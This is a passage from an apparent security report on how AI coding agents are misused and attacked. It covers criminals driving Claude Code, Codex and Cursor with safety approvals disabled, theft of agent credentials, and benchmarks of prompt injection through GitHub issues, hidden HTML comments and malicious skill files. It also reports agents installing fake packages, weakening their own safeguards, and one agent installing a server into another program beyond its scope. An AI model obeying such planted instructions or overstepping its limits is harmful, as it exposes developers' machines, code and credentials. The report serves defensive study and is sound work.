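Anthropic sees attackers through their use of its models, so its cases don't depend on an exposed server. They include a Russian espionage group and a Chinese-speaking team that ran vulnerability research around the clock. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and it says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

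### Aur0ra's use of Cursor

The ransomware crew Aur0ra, also spelled Aurora, by contrast already had a criminal business. Ransomware crews encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, and Aur0ra also steals data and threatens to publish it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* describes Gambit Security's study of how the crew ran Claude Sonnet through Cursor's agent. The agent surveyed victims' systems and installed a VPN client, among other tasks, but it did not always succeed.

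Sources disagree about the scale. Infosecurity Magazine reports ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026. The analysis site OODA Loop cites a Reuters count of at least seven breached companies and gives 21 May as the end date, as does the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1661*. The counts may differ partly because an agent session aimed at a company doesn't prove that the attack succeeded.

Vali Cyber, a security company, reports that core members maintain the malware and the extortion site while affiliates carry out the break-ins. One Russian-speaking affiliate compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries, but the recovered Cursor sessions cover only ten targets. He may have compromised about half of these organisations without Cursor.

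This is the closest any of these cases comes to a comparison, but it is weak because some sessions may be missing and he may have turned to Cursor mainly for unfamiliar systems. Still, it suggests that this affiliate used the agent as one tool among several, whereas the OALABS attacker ran nearly all his hacking through Claude. OODA Loop likens the Aur0ra operator to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call.

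### When the intruder controls the machine

The OALABS case only partly fits this threat model's definition of misuse. The attacker used a developer's installation and a stranger's server without permission. But neither agent started with access to the 14 companies, and he gained mainly labour and know-how from them. The attack did not depend on the victims using a coding agent, so no sandbox or approval setting of theirs could have stopped him. Comparing the agents' settings with expected ones could not have raised an alarm on the server either, because an owner has no expected settings for an agent that an intruder brought in.

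Whoever controls a machine can turn off an agent's local limits or bring in another copy with different settings. CloudSEK, a security company, found an operator deliberately running Claude Code and Codex with every safety approval disabled. A French-speaking actor in the Cisco Talos study used a permission file to approve 121 command patterns in advance, including calls to test stolen credentials.

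Central management doesn't solve this, because an intruder who signs in to Codex with another account doesn't receive the company's cloud policy. A policy file that only administrators can edit is somewhat better, since an intruder with ordinary user rights can't change it, but he can still run commands without an agent. The useful controls are the ones he can't switch off from the machine.

**Detection by the provider.** The models ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, so the prompts and command results passed through computers that the attacker did not control. This is probably true of many similar attacks, since Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models. But providers have difficulty recognizing misuse, because professional security testers ask for much the same work as criminals, and a provider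 usually can't tell whether a target's owner has agreed to it.

OALABS opposes broader refusals for this reason. It argues that they would hinder defenders more than attackers, who can switch to less restrictive models such as Kimi. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and finish the task with an uncensored one. Blocks also hindered OALABS's own defensive work when it was building its log tool. These are good objections to broader refusals, but they don't rule out investigating suspicious accounts. A provider can review an account's activity over weeks and notice stolen databases from a dozen unrelated companies, even if no single request looks criminal.

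According to VPNCentral, OpenAI says it has trained Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as credential theft, and uses automated systems to monitor for signs of hacking. Anthropic has added safeguards to Claude Fable 5 that redirect risky requests to the less capable Claude Opus. Kashif points out that the OALABS attacker used Opus for all his hacking. Redirection may deny attackers Fable's extra ability, but it doesn't prevent the harm they can already do with Opus.

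In its September report, Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described there, used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The operations, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, included data thefts by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Anthropic banned the suspected affiliates' accounts.

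Bans often come too late for the first victims. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a cloud environment in about three hours. A ban is also less effective against someone with stolen access. In the OALABS case, banning the developer's account could have locked out its rightful owner while the attacker tried another installation from his archives.

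The misuse has continued. *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that a campaign assisted by Claude Code reached 429 WordPress administration panels and took the records from four organisations.

Claude Code and Codex stop working if they can't reach their models. Many servers have no reason to contact Anthropic or OpenAI, so the hosting company or the organisation's network team can block those connections with a firewall. If the firewall permits only the destinations the server needs, it will also block most attacks on other companies from that server. It must be outside the compromised machine, because the intruder could change settings on the machine itself, such as Codex's list of allowed domains. He could still move to a less restricted server if he can find one.

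This is harder on a developer's laptop, which needs to reach the model provider and many other sites. A firewall there can limit uploads to unfamiliar destinations, but it can't distinguish the developer's instructions to the agent from an intruder's.

**Endpoint monitoring.** Monitoring software on each machine can report which programs start, which files they read and where they connect. An intruder with full control may be able to stop it, so it should send its records off the machine immediately, and the security team should treat a sudden stop in those records as a warning. VPNCentral recommends looking for coding agents on servers that don't normally run them, and for databases or credentials copied to unusual places. A coding agent would have been conspicuous on the server in the OALABS case, but on a developer's laptop, where agents are normal, the team would have to look for unusual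 behaviour by the agent.

The companies that the attacker breached do not operate any of these controls. Their best defence was to install available fixes and replace weak passwords, because he relied on those passwords and on publicly known flaws, some of them years old. These steps would have closed the same routes to both people and agents.

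## Stolen keys and accounts: the OpenCode breach and the Aoki malware

The OALABS attacker copied a developer's entire Claude Code installation. A thief can get much of the same access by stealing just the credentials that an agent uses with its model provider and other services. The owner's sandbox and approval settings don't apply on the thief's machine.

### What each credential gives a thief

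| Credential | Common storage places | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API key: a fixed string that a program sends with each request to a model provider | Configuration files, environment variables, online services that pass requests to the provider | Run models at the owner's expense until someone revokes the key |
| Login token: proof that a user has already signed in | Browser cookies, the agent's own files, the operating system's keyring | Use the account as its owner, including reading past conversations |
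| Tool token: permission to act in another service, such as GitHub or Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Settings for MCP servers, environment variables, the agent's own files | Read or change code, start build jobs or open cloud storage, as far as the token allows |

API keys are the easiest stolen credentials to turn into money. Okta, which sells login services to companies, cites a stolen key that cost an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits.

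A thief with a stolen Claude session token can read the conversation history and may reach connected services and billing pages, according to Security Arsenal (2026). Those conversations often contain source code, incident reports and customer data pasted into prompts. The session records that agents keep on the laptop can be just as revealing.

### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent whose chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July 2026. Its maker, Anomaly, also runs OpenCode Console, an online service that lets a team share access to AI models. Poireault (2026) explains in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that Console stores the team's provider keys and uses them to authenticate members' requests, so members never see the keys. This protects a company from staff who are careless with keys, but puts many companies'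 keys in one place.

On 16 October 2026, someone gained access to an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode announced the breach the next day and said it had affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. It emailed these users to say that their saved keys for providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic might have been exposed. Dax Raad, a co-founder of Anomaly, said the breach involved only Console and not the OpenCode agent.

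The percentage can't be converted into a number of victims because the announcement didn't include the number of Console users, and the 13 million figure covers OpenCode as a whole. One workspace can also hold keys that a whole team depends on.

Some users had already found unauthorised charges on their accounts. *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) reports charges of $400 at Anthropic for one user and about €200 at Google for another, whose project Google suspended for excessive use. 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026) describes a loss of more than $1,700 and accounts that topped up automatically as the thief drained them. For one developer, the worst result was an outage. The sudden spending triggered Google Cloud's fraud controls, which shut down the developer's production account, according to FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026). These figures come from people who posted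 their bills, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss.

OpenCode described the incident as "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It requires a large amount of output, preferably from the best models, and stolen keys let an attacker get it without paying. 新智元 reports that the thief used top models heavily.

But a thief who resold the access would run up similar bills, and Okta found vendors openly selling stolen AI sessions. The providers might be able to tell distillation from resale by the prompts, because distillation tends to use large batches of systematic questions, while many customers use resold access for unrelated work. OpenCode's announcement included no evidence of this kind.

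FintecDaily's headline writers accuse OpenCode of shifting the blame, which may be unfair, since the company did admit that someone had entered its system. But "distillation" at most explains what the thief wanted the keys for, not why a system being phased out still held working keys.

OpenCode said it couldn't share more while it was dealing with the incident. In its announcement, it didn't explain how the intruder got in, how long the access lasted, how many keys were in the system, whether they were encrypted or who would pay the bills. Because the length of the access is unknown, the security company Safeguard advises users to look for unfamiliar charges from before 16 October as well. It also warns that the thief may still have a key that shows no suspicious use.

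### Aoki and other infostealers

Thieves also take credentials directly from developers' machines with infostealers, a type of malware that copies passwords, cookies and keys and sends them to its operator. On 15 October 2026, the security company Symantec reported that new versions of the Aoki infostealer target coding agents. Earlier versions concentrated on browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets.

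*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) lists what the newest version of the malware steals. It copies a Claude settings file, cookies from the Claude desktop app, ChatGPT cookies and two Codex files. One of the Codex files is an `.env` file, where API keys are usually stored. The malware also takes AWS credentials and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro.

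This is good evidence of what Aoki can steal, but Coker gives no number of victims. Symantec calls the malware sparsely documented and doesn't know who runs it. Other infostealers have similar targets. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes one with a module for stealing data from eight AI and coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A week after Symantec's report, Boero's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (2026) covered another, Aokigahara, found by the security company Check Point. The similar names suggest a connection with Aoki, but this is unconfirmed.

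Symantec's researchers infer that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that AI platforms account for only about 5% of the secrets that infostealers take, against 46% for AWS. Three older infostealers, Lumma, RedLine and Vidar, cause 85.7% of the incidents in that data, so newcomers such as Aoki cause a small share at most. The 5% figure doesn't measure how much criminals value AI keys, because it also depends on how many victims had one to steal.

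Older infostealers can take AI logins without a special module, because many of these logins are ordinary browser cookies. On 2 August 2026, a seller on Telegram gave away data stolen from 5,871 infected machines. Okta examined the data and found Anthropic login tokens from 404 of the machines, about 7%, and Cursor tokens from 26. Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 had not yet expired. Okta also found 24 API keys that still worked.

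Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens. That conclusion depends on counting every Google login as AI-related, because Google uses the same sign-on for Gemini and email. The Anthropic and Cursor numbers are a better guide to the risk for coding agents.

### Why a stolen login looks like ordinary use

When a developer signs in, the service checks a password and often a second factor, such as a code from a phone. It then issues a token, which the browser or agent sends with every later request so the developer doesn't have to sign in again. For those requests, the service mainly checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired. A thief who sends the same token gets the same access, and no failed password attempt or new login appears in the records.

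A service can look for other signs, such as a session that jumps between countries faster than anyone could travel. Criminals have tools for avoiding these checks, such as the "anti-detect" browsers Okta describes. These browsers load stolen session data and send traffic through proxies, which can make the traffic appear to come from a plausible place.

Coding agents probably make detection harder because their normal use is irregular. A developer may start a job at midnight that sends thousands of requests from a rented server, a pattern that would be alarming in an email account.

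A thief who uses a stolen account for free computing may still be detected through the bill. 杨 reports that some OpenCode users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode told them about the breach. A thief who only reads a month of old conversations might never trigger such an alert.

SOCRadar, a security company, advises against treating unexpected Claude usage as only a billing problem. The malware that stole the session may also have taken SSH keys, cloud credentials and source code from the same machine.

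### The dispute over Cursor's credential storage

In April 2026, the security company LayerX reported that Cursor kept API keys and login tokens in a local database that any installed extension could read. Extensions are editor add-ons, such as colour themes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026), a malicious extension needed no special permission to read the database, and the developer saw no warning. LayerX called this a vulnerability and rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. Cursor reportedly replied that users are responsible for defining trust boundaries.

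There is a technical case for Cursor's position. Extensions in editors like Cursor generally run with the developer's access to files, so a malicious one could read SSH keys and `.env` files even if Cursor moved its tokens somewhere safer. On this view, installing an extension means trusting it, as with any other program.

But Cursor gave developers no way to install a theme and deny it access to the credential database. Only Cursor can decide where it stores its tokens, and operating systems already provide keyrings for storing credentials. A malicious extension could still do harm if Cursor used a keyring, but Cursor still shouldn't leave tokens where every extension can read them. Customers are responsible only for choosing which extensions to install.

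The flaw was unresolved as of 28 April 2026. A company that uses Cursor should check how its installed version stores tokens and allow only extensions that someone has reviewed.

### Controls and what each one stops

**System keyrings.** A keyring is an encrypted store, managed by the operating system, that releases secrets to programs on request. OpenAI configures Codex to keep its employees' logins and MCP server tokens there. Malware that copies a list of known files, as Aoki does, won't find those tokens in Codex's folder, but it may find a key in a stored session if a command printed one. More capable malware may request the secrets from the keyring or read them from memory. Google began encrypting sensitive Chrome data in 2024 to protect it from infostealers, but Okta reports that the infostealers' developers quickly found workarounds.

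OpenAI requires its employees to sign in to Codex only through its own ChatGPT workspace, which stops them from using personal accounts or stray API keys for company work. The rule does much less against theft, because the managed configuration that contains it isn't on the thief's computer, and a token stolen from an employee already belongs to the company's workspace.

OAuth lets an agent use an access token that expires within minutes or hours, so a thief who steals only that token has little time to use it. The agent can get new access tokens with a longer-lived refresh token. Okta advises storing the refresh token in a keyring, because a thief who gets it can keep obtaining new access. Narrow permissions limit the damage a thief can do while a token works.

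Some services can also tie a token to one device, so a copy won't work on another. Chrome supports this for browser sessions, but each website has to add support too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage. A company can get a similar effect by accepting requests only from its own network addresses. Neither measure stops a thief who works through the infected machine.

**Spending limits.** A spending cap on an API key limits the bill but doesn't protect data. A prepaid balance doesn't limit spending if the account tops itself up automatically, as some OpenCode users discovered. Reaching a cap can also take a live product offline, which is one reason to give each service its own key. Safeguard advises Console users to add a dedicated, restricted key instead of reusing the production key.

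**Revocation.** Revoking a key or token stops a thief from using it. Safeguard recommends creating a replacement first, so that software that depends on the old key keeps working, then revoking the old key and testing that it fails. If a thief is already spending heavily, it may cost less to revoke the old key first and accept a short outage. In the OpenCode case, 新智元 quotes Lydia Hallie of Anthropic as saying the company had itself revoked every Claude key it suspected had leaked.

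SOCRadar advises cleaning a machine infected with an infostealer before signing in again, because the malware could copy the new token too. In the meantime, the developer can use another device to sign out of all existing sessions. Revoking access can't undo what the thief has already done with it, such as copying a repository or creating a new key.

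## Malicious bug reports: the IssueTrojanBench experiment

An outsider can misuse a coding agent without stealing a credential, by writing text that the agent acts on. Bug reports, which GitHub calls issues, are a convenient place for such text because anyone with an account can open one on most public projects. When a developer tells an agent to fix an issue, the report becomes the agent's task. The agent reads the description, the comments and any linked documents, then runs commands with the developer's access.

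### Harmful tasks and hidden instructions

Some attacks openly give the agent a harmful task, such as deleting system files. The model can refuse if it recognises the harm, whoever is asking. Other attacks hide an instruction in something the agent reads during a legitimate job, such as a linked PDF or a comment in the source code. The model could also refuse these because the instruction didn't come from the developer.

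Bug reports blur this distinction because the developer has asked the agent to act on them. If a report lists a package as necessary to reproduce the bug, installing it is arguably part of the job. An agent that ignored everything outsiders wrote couldn't fix the bugs they report.

Developers can miss malicious instructions in a bug report even if they read it before the agent does. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) describes an issue about a broken login button that has instructions hidden in an HTML comment. GitHub's web page doesn't display the comment, but the agent receives it with the rest of the text.

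### How the experiment worked

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) measured how often coding agents carry out malicious requests in issues. The researchers tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, using OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the researchers started with six legitimate issues from two Python projects, SymPy (a mathematics library) and requests (a library for fetching web pages). They turned these into 696 malicious variants and ran each one on six combinations of agent and model, for 4,176 runs, all with the same developer prompt.

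Each variant contained a request for one of four harmful actions: installing a fake package, changing configuration or instruction files to weaken the agent's safeguards, creating a hidden script that would run later, or writing a script that overloads the machine with thousands of threads. The researchers put the request in the issue itself, an issue comment, a PDF, a website, a source code comment or the text description of an image. They also varied its position, language, capitalisation and font size.

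A run counted as a successful attack if the agent carried out the unsafe action. The 2,776 successes and 1,400 rejections add up to all 4,176 runs, so the results have no category for partial completion.

### Results by request, agent and model

Overall, the agents carried out the unsafe action in 66.5% of runs. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) gives the rate for each kind of request.

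| What the issue asked for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a fake package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the agent's safeguards | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that runs later | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine | 24.9% |

Developers install packages all the time, so a request to install another looks routine. A request to start 10,000 threads is harder to explain as part of a bug fix.

Attacks succeeded most often against Codex Desktop (79.2%), followed by Cursor (66.5%) and Claude Code (41.1%). This ranking is weak evidence about the products themselves because they ran different models. Hyrax reports that Cursor's rate was also 41.1% with Sonnet 4.6 but rose to 84.8% with GPT-5.3 Codex. Codex Desktop's rate was also 84.8% with that model, and 73.6% with GPT-5.4. The published averages are consistent with Cursor running all three models, Codex Desktop running the two from OpenAI, and Claude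 Code running only Sonnet.

*When Your Issue Tracker Becomes an Attack Vector* (2026) reports that Sonnet blocked every request for a hidden script or an overload, but accepted 83.3% of the fake packages and 69.4% of the changes to safeguards. These figures probably come from a subset of the runs, because they imply an overall rate slightly below 41.1%. Either way, a model that refuses obviously destructive requests can still install a malicious package.

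In 82.9% of the 1,400 rejected runs, the model explicitly refused. In the other 17.1%, it distrusted the source of the request, mainly when the source was an image description. Requests in image descriptions succeeded only 16.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for each of the other five locations. Spotlighting, a defense that puts markers around outside text to identify it as data, didn't stop the attacks.

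None of the rejections came from the agents' own defences. That is a serious result for the configurations tested, but it doesn't show that sandboxes and approval prompts are useless. Under the defaults described earlier, Codex has to ask for approval before running a command outside the sandbox to reach the network. If a tester approves every request or runs the agent with full access, those controls don't block anything.

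### Why 66.5% is not the chance of a breach

The overall rate is 66.5%, or 2,776 of the 4,176 times the researchers gave an agent a malicious issue. To estimate its chance of a breach, a company would also need to know how often attackers send it such issues, how many of those issues reach an agent, and how often the agent's action leads to real harm.

Suppose a company expects two malicious issues a year and gives half its issues to agents. If the agents comply 66.5% of the time and other controls prevent harm in 70% of those cases, the expected number of harmful incidents is 2 × 0.5 × 0.665 × 0.3, or about 0.2 a year. All of these inputs except the 66.5% are invented. A popular public project whose agent automatically works on every issue could face a much higher risk with the same model.

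The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. It equals the unweighted average of the four rates in the table, which is consistent with an equal number of runs for each kind of request. A benchmark containing only fake packages would have produced a rate of about 97%, and one containing only overload scripts about 25%.

The result is less precise than the number of runs makes it look. All the variants came from six issues, and moving, translating or resizing the text made almost no difference, so many variants were close to repeats of the same test. The margin of error is therefore wider than the usual figure for 4,176 independent runs, about 1.4 percentage points. The finding that these agents often comply is solid, but the exact percentage could easily change with six different issues.

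The developer's own request may also affect how often attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) examines this by varying the task, the prompt style and the agent's rules across 1,920 runs on 20 repositories with planted attacks. IssueTrojanBench used a single prompt, so its results can't show whether a different task or wording would change the rate.

### Malicious skill files

Attackers can also reach an agent through a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that a developer installs to help the agent with a particular kind of task. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) took 471 commands from a library that security teams use to simulate attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 malicious skills. Each skill presented its command as a setup step that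 the agent had to complete before other work.

The researchers gave the skills to Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code and asked each agent to build a small web app. The agents could act without approval and had 120 seconds. The attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of Gemini CLI's completed runs and 71.6–74.0% of Qwen Code's, depending on how the researchers handled disputed cases.

Yang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent either said it would run the command or actually ran it. They could confirm that a command ran in only one of 5,629 runs, which they attribute to the short time limit and a restrictive sandbox. This is plausible, since an agent might announce a step and run out of time before completing it. But it means the study measures willingness more than damage, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with those from IssueTrojanBench.

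Even willingness was hard to measure. Three language models judged each transcript and decided by majority vote. For Qwen Code, they agreed no more often than chance. One judge alone would have put the willingness rate at 22.4%, and another at 94.8%. A researcher then labelled a sample of the disputed transcripts without seeing the votes, which gave an estimate of 70.9%. This estimate supports the majority result, but the gap between the judges shows how misleading a single automated judge could have been.

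The agents explicitly recognised the threat in only 1.99% of runs. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent either never mentioned the setup step or mentioned it and went on with the web app. Qwen Code sometimes skipped the step as irrelevant to the task. It accepted 38.5% of commands that send data elsewhere, while Gemini CLI accepted 95.5%.

Yang and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in public registries, or about 0.16%. Developers might encounter malicious skills at a different rate, because they don't choose skills at random and attackers can imitate the names of trusted brands.

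### Defences inside and outside the model

In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added security rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, to make models refuse more attacks. They generated the rules from known attacks and tested them on six models with RedCode, a benchmark of harmful coding tasks. A general set of rules reduced the attack success rate from 67.4% to 43.6%, and rules written for the specific type of attack reduced it to 14.5%.

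Defenders can achieve the lower figure only if they know the type of attack in advance, which is unrealistic for an agent that handles bug reports from strangers. The defence also weakened when the researchers reworded the same requests as role-play scenarios. On these, the general rules did worse than Llama Guard 3, an existing filter that uses a separate model to check requests.

Some attacks failed even though the model didn't refuse. With one version of the general rules, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of harmful requests, yet 92.5% of its attempts failed to complete the attack. Such failures are less dependable protection than refusal, because the model still tried to comply.

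With the general rules, the models refused an average of 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the agents could still complete those tasks. RedCode's requests are also openly harmful, and the researchers make no claim about instructions planted in project files, so their results don't establish that SkillShield would stop a malicious issue from getting an agent to install a fake package.

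Gore focused on controls outside the model. His 23 tests covered Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, both initially set to allow every action. He then added a content filter, a skill scanner, limits on tools and an operating-system sandbox. Claude Code's score rose from 60.9% to 87.0%, and Codex's from 45.7% to 69.6%.

The content filter didn't improve either agent's score on the nine tests designed for it. It responded in only one of them, and elsewhere it misclassified the skill scanner as an attack. Gore packaged the other three controls into SHarD, a harness that developers can install with one command. SHarD scored 100% on the tests for those controls and 78.3% on the full set. The skill scanner increased test times from 18–30 seconds to between about two and eight minutes.

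Gore was checking whether each control worked at all, so a score of 87.0% doesn't mean that 13% of attacks would succeed. Some tests checked that the agent could still do permitted things, such as opening an allowed website. Gore also gave half a point when an attack only partly succeeded, for example when the model read a malicious instruction but didn't follow it.

| Study | Where the harmful request appeared | Test conditions | What the percentage measures |
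|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Issues and related material | Three commercial agents, one developer prompt | Unsafe actions carried out |
| Yang and colleagues | Installed skills | Automatic approval, 120-second limit | Stated intent or confirmed execution |
| Wu and colleagues | The user's own request | Containers without outside network access | Harmful tasks completed |
| Gore | Files, web pages, skills, an MCP server and direct requests | All actions allowed, then controls added | Points earned on 23 tests |

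One of Gore's tests shows why limits outside the model are valuable. He asked the Pi coding agent, running without added controls, to connect to a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, so the agent searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that confined the agent to its project folder could have prevented this.

### Human review, real projects and newer models

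An attentive developer might notice a fake package in an approval prompt or an odd request in the issue. The 66.5% rate is therefore most relevant to agents that work on issues with little supervision.

Hyrax, which sells automated code review, argues that reviewing the agent's changes before merging them could catch all four kinds of attack. That is reasonable for a hidden script or an altered configuration file, but the review would come too late for a malicious package, which can run code on the developer's machine as soon as the agent installs it.

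SymPy and requests are real projects, but both are public Python libraries. A company's private code may use other languages, an internal package registry and a different build system. The benchmark's requests were fixed, while real attackers can adapt. They might study a project's past issues, imitate a regular contributor and revise a request that failed.

GPT-5.4 resisted more attacks than GPT-5.3 Codex, and Sonnet 4.6 resisted far more than either, so the choice of model makes a large difference. The experiment predates GPT-6 Astra, and its results are out of date for the newest models. A company should run this kind of test on its current model and settings, then repeat it after updates.

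### What a sandbox can still limit

A sandbox's limits still apply when a malicious bug report misleads the model. With the network off, the agent can't download a fake package from inside the sandbox. The protection ends if the developer approves the installation outside the sandbox, as in the charting library example. Limiting network access to the public package registry doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can publish the fake package there. A private registry of reviewed packages would be safer.

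A sandbox can also protect an agent's settings, but it often leaves the agent's written instructions editable. Codex keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only, but AGENTS.md, where many teams write rules for their agents, is normally editable. *When AGENTS.md Is the Target* (2026) recommends requiring review of changes to AGENTS.md before they enter the shared repository. This protects colleagues, but the next session on the same laptop could still read the altered local copy. The sandbox should therefore also block writes to AGENTS.md.

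While the agent is working, the sandbox also limits what a hidden script can read and reach. Like the altered build script described earlier, the hidden script becomes more dangerous when someone later runs it outside the sandbox. Codex protects the `.git` folder, which prevents one version of this attack, in which Git runs the script automatically.

File and network rules don't necessarily stop a script from using all the machine's memory or processing power. A company also needs resource limits, which containers can provide.

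A sandbox offers the least protection against malicious code in the product itself, because editing source code is the agent's job and the sandbox has to permit it. The request can also look harmless. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) divided the work of creating a vulnerability into a series of routine development tickets. Nine commercial coding agents produced the vulnerable code in 53–86% of cases, with only two refusals in the whole experiment. When asked directly for the same result, four agents produced it in 0–20.4% of cases.

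AI reviewers then approved 24.8% of the vulnerable changes. Human reviewers may do better, but a reviewer who sees only the latest ticket could miss a flaw that depends on several earlier tickets. Projects that let outsiders propose work for agents therefore need to test the combined code for security flaws before release, even if each change looks harmless.

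## Approving commands: Claude Code's saved permissions and a test of review by consequences

A developer can review an agent's commands only if the agent still asks for approval. Claude Code's approval prompt includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again", which is tempting when the agent runs the same test or database query many times.

### How one approval becomes a standing rule

When a developer chooses that option, Claude Code adds an allow rule to `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. Matching commands then run without a prompt until someone removes the rule.

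A rule can be a pattern that covers many commands or the exact text of one. A pattern that covers anything beginning with `psql`, a database program, would also permit commands that delete tables. An exact rule permits only the command the developer saw, but it is more likely to leak a secret, because if the command contains a password, Claude Code writes the password to the file in plain text.

Even if a rule allows only one exact command, what that command does can change. If it runs a script in the project, anyone who edits the script, including the agent, changes what the rule permits.

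Each saved approval gives the agent more permissions. Each may be sensible on its own, but nobody decides that the agent should have all of them together. Every saved rule that the organisation's policy doesn't permit is drift. The security company Apiiro found evidence of this build-up when it studied public copies of the file that stores these rules in November 2026. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that about one in ten files over 8 KB contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. A longer file contains more saved commands, so it is more likely that one includes a password.

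Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with the models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 and attributes it to Claude Code itself. It compared 16 coding agents and found that Claude Code was the only one that wrote the full approved command to a project file by default.

### Apiiro's count of published secrets

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November, partly through GitHub's code search. It found 104,185 copies of the settings file, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). About 1.1% of these copies (1,122) contained at least one secret. Apiiro then looked at older versions of the file, at the shared settings file `.claude/settings.json`, and at agent transcripts that developers had stored in repositories.

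| Where the secrets were | Number of secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,379, in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of that file, and no longer in the current copy | 734 |
| Shared settings, transcripts and other places | 426 (the remainder) |
| Total | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

The 1,122 local settings files contain 1,379 secrets. Another 1,160 secrets were elsewhere, which gives the total of 2,539 in Smith (2026), *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*. Two press reports give the 1,122 incorrectly. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files, which would make the total only 2,282. The headline of Maldonado (2026), *Credenciales de Claude Code filtradas en 1.122 repos públicos*, gives 1,122 as the number of repositories.

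Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a provider's key format (636 of the 1,379) or appeared with the address of a public host (743). Apiiro didn't try any of them, so it doesn't know how many still worked. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key was valid. The total probably includes some keys that no longer worked, but it leaves out passwords for private hosts and everything in private repositories.

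Database passwords were the largest group, with 379. Apiiro also found 225 keys and tokens for Supabase, a hosted database service, and 43 SSH logins to public servers. One password was for the owner account of a medical records app's database. The secrets came from 63 identifiable organisations and from individuals' projects.

Many of the secrets had been public for a long time. IT Post reports that a median of 217 days had passed since a file with a secret was first committed, and more than a year in 118 repositories. Apiiro also found the same secrets in 211 forks, which are copies of the projects that other people made and the original owner can't delete.

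In February, ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) had already described developers pushing agents' settings folders to public repositories. In April, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reported that the security company Lakera had scanned roughly 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Lakera found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files contained live credentials. That is about 8%, far above Apiiro's 1.1%, but the two studies used different samples and definitions of a secret, so the gap isn't good evidence that package publishers are more careless.

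### From a private file to a public commit

When Claude Code first writes the file inside a Git repository, it tries to keep the file private by adding it to the developer's global ignore list, which tells Git to leave it out of commits. But that list covers only one user on one machine, and Claude Code doesn't change the project's own `.gitignore`, which is shared with the repository. The protection also fails if the folder becomes a repository later or if Git already tracks the file.

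Here is an invented example. A shop's security policy requires a prompt every time an agent contacts the live order system. A developer asks Claude Code why some orders are missing. The agent finds a key in a configuration file and proposes a command that includes it. The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves this rule:

```
"allow": [
  "Bash(ORDERS_KEY=FAKE-KEY-1234 ./scripts/check-orders.sh)"
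]
```

| Step | What happens | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer approves the command | None from the approval alone, because the policy allows approved commands |
| Saved rule | The same command can now run without a prompt | **Drift**, because the policy requires a prompt each time |
| Commit | The developer turns the folder into a Git repository and tells the agent to commit everything | The key enters the project's history, still on the laptop |
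| Publication | The developer pushes the project to a public GitHub repository | **Exposure**, because anyone can read the key |
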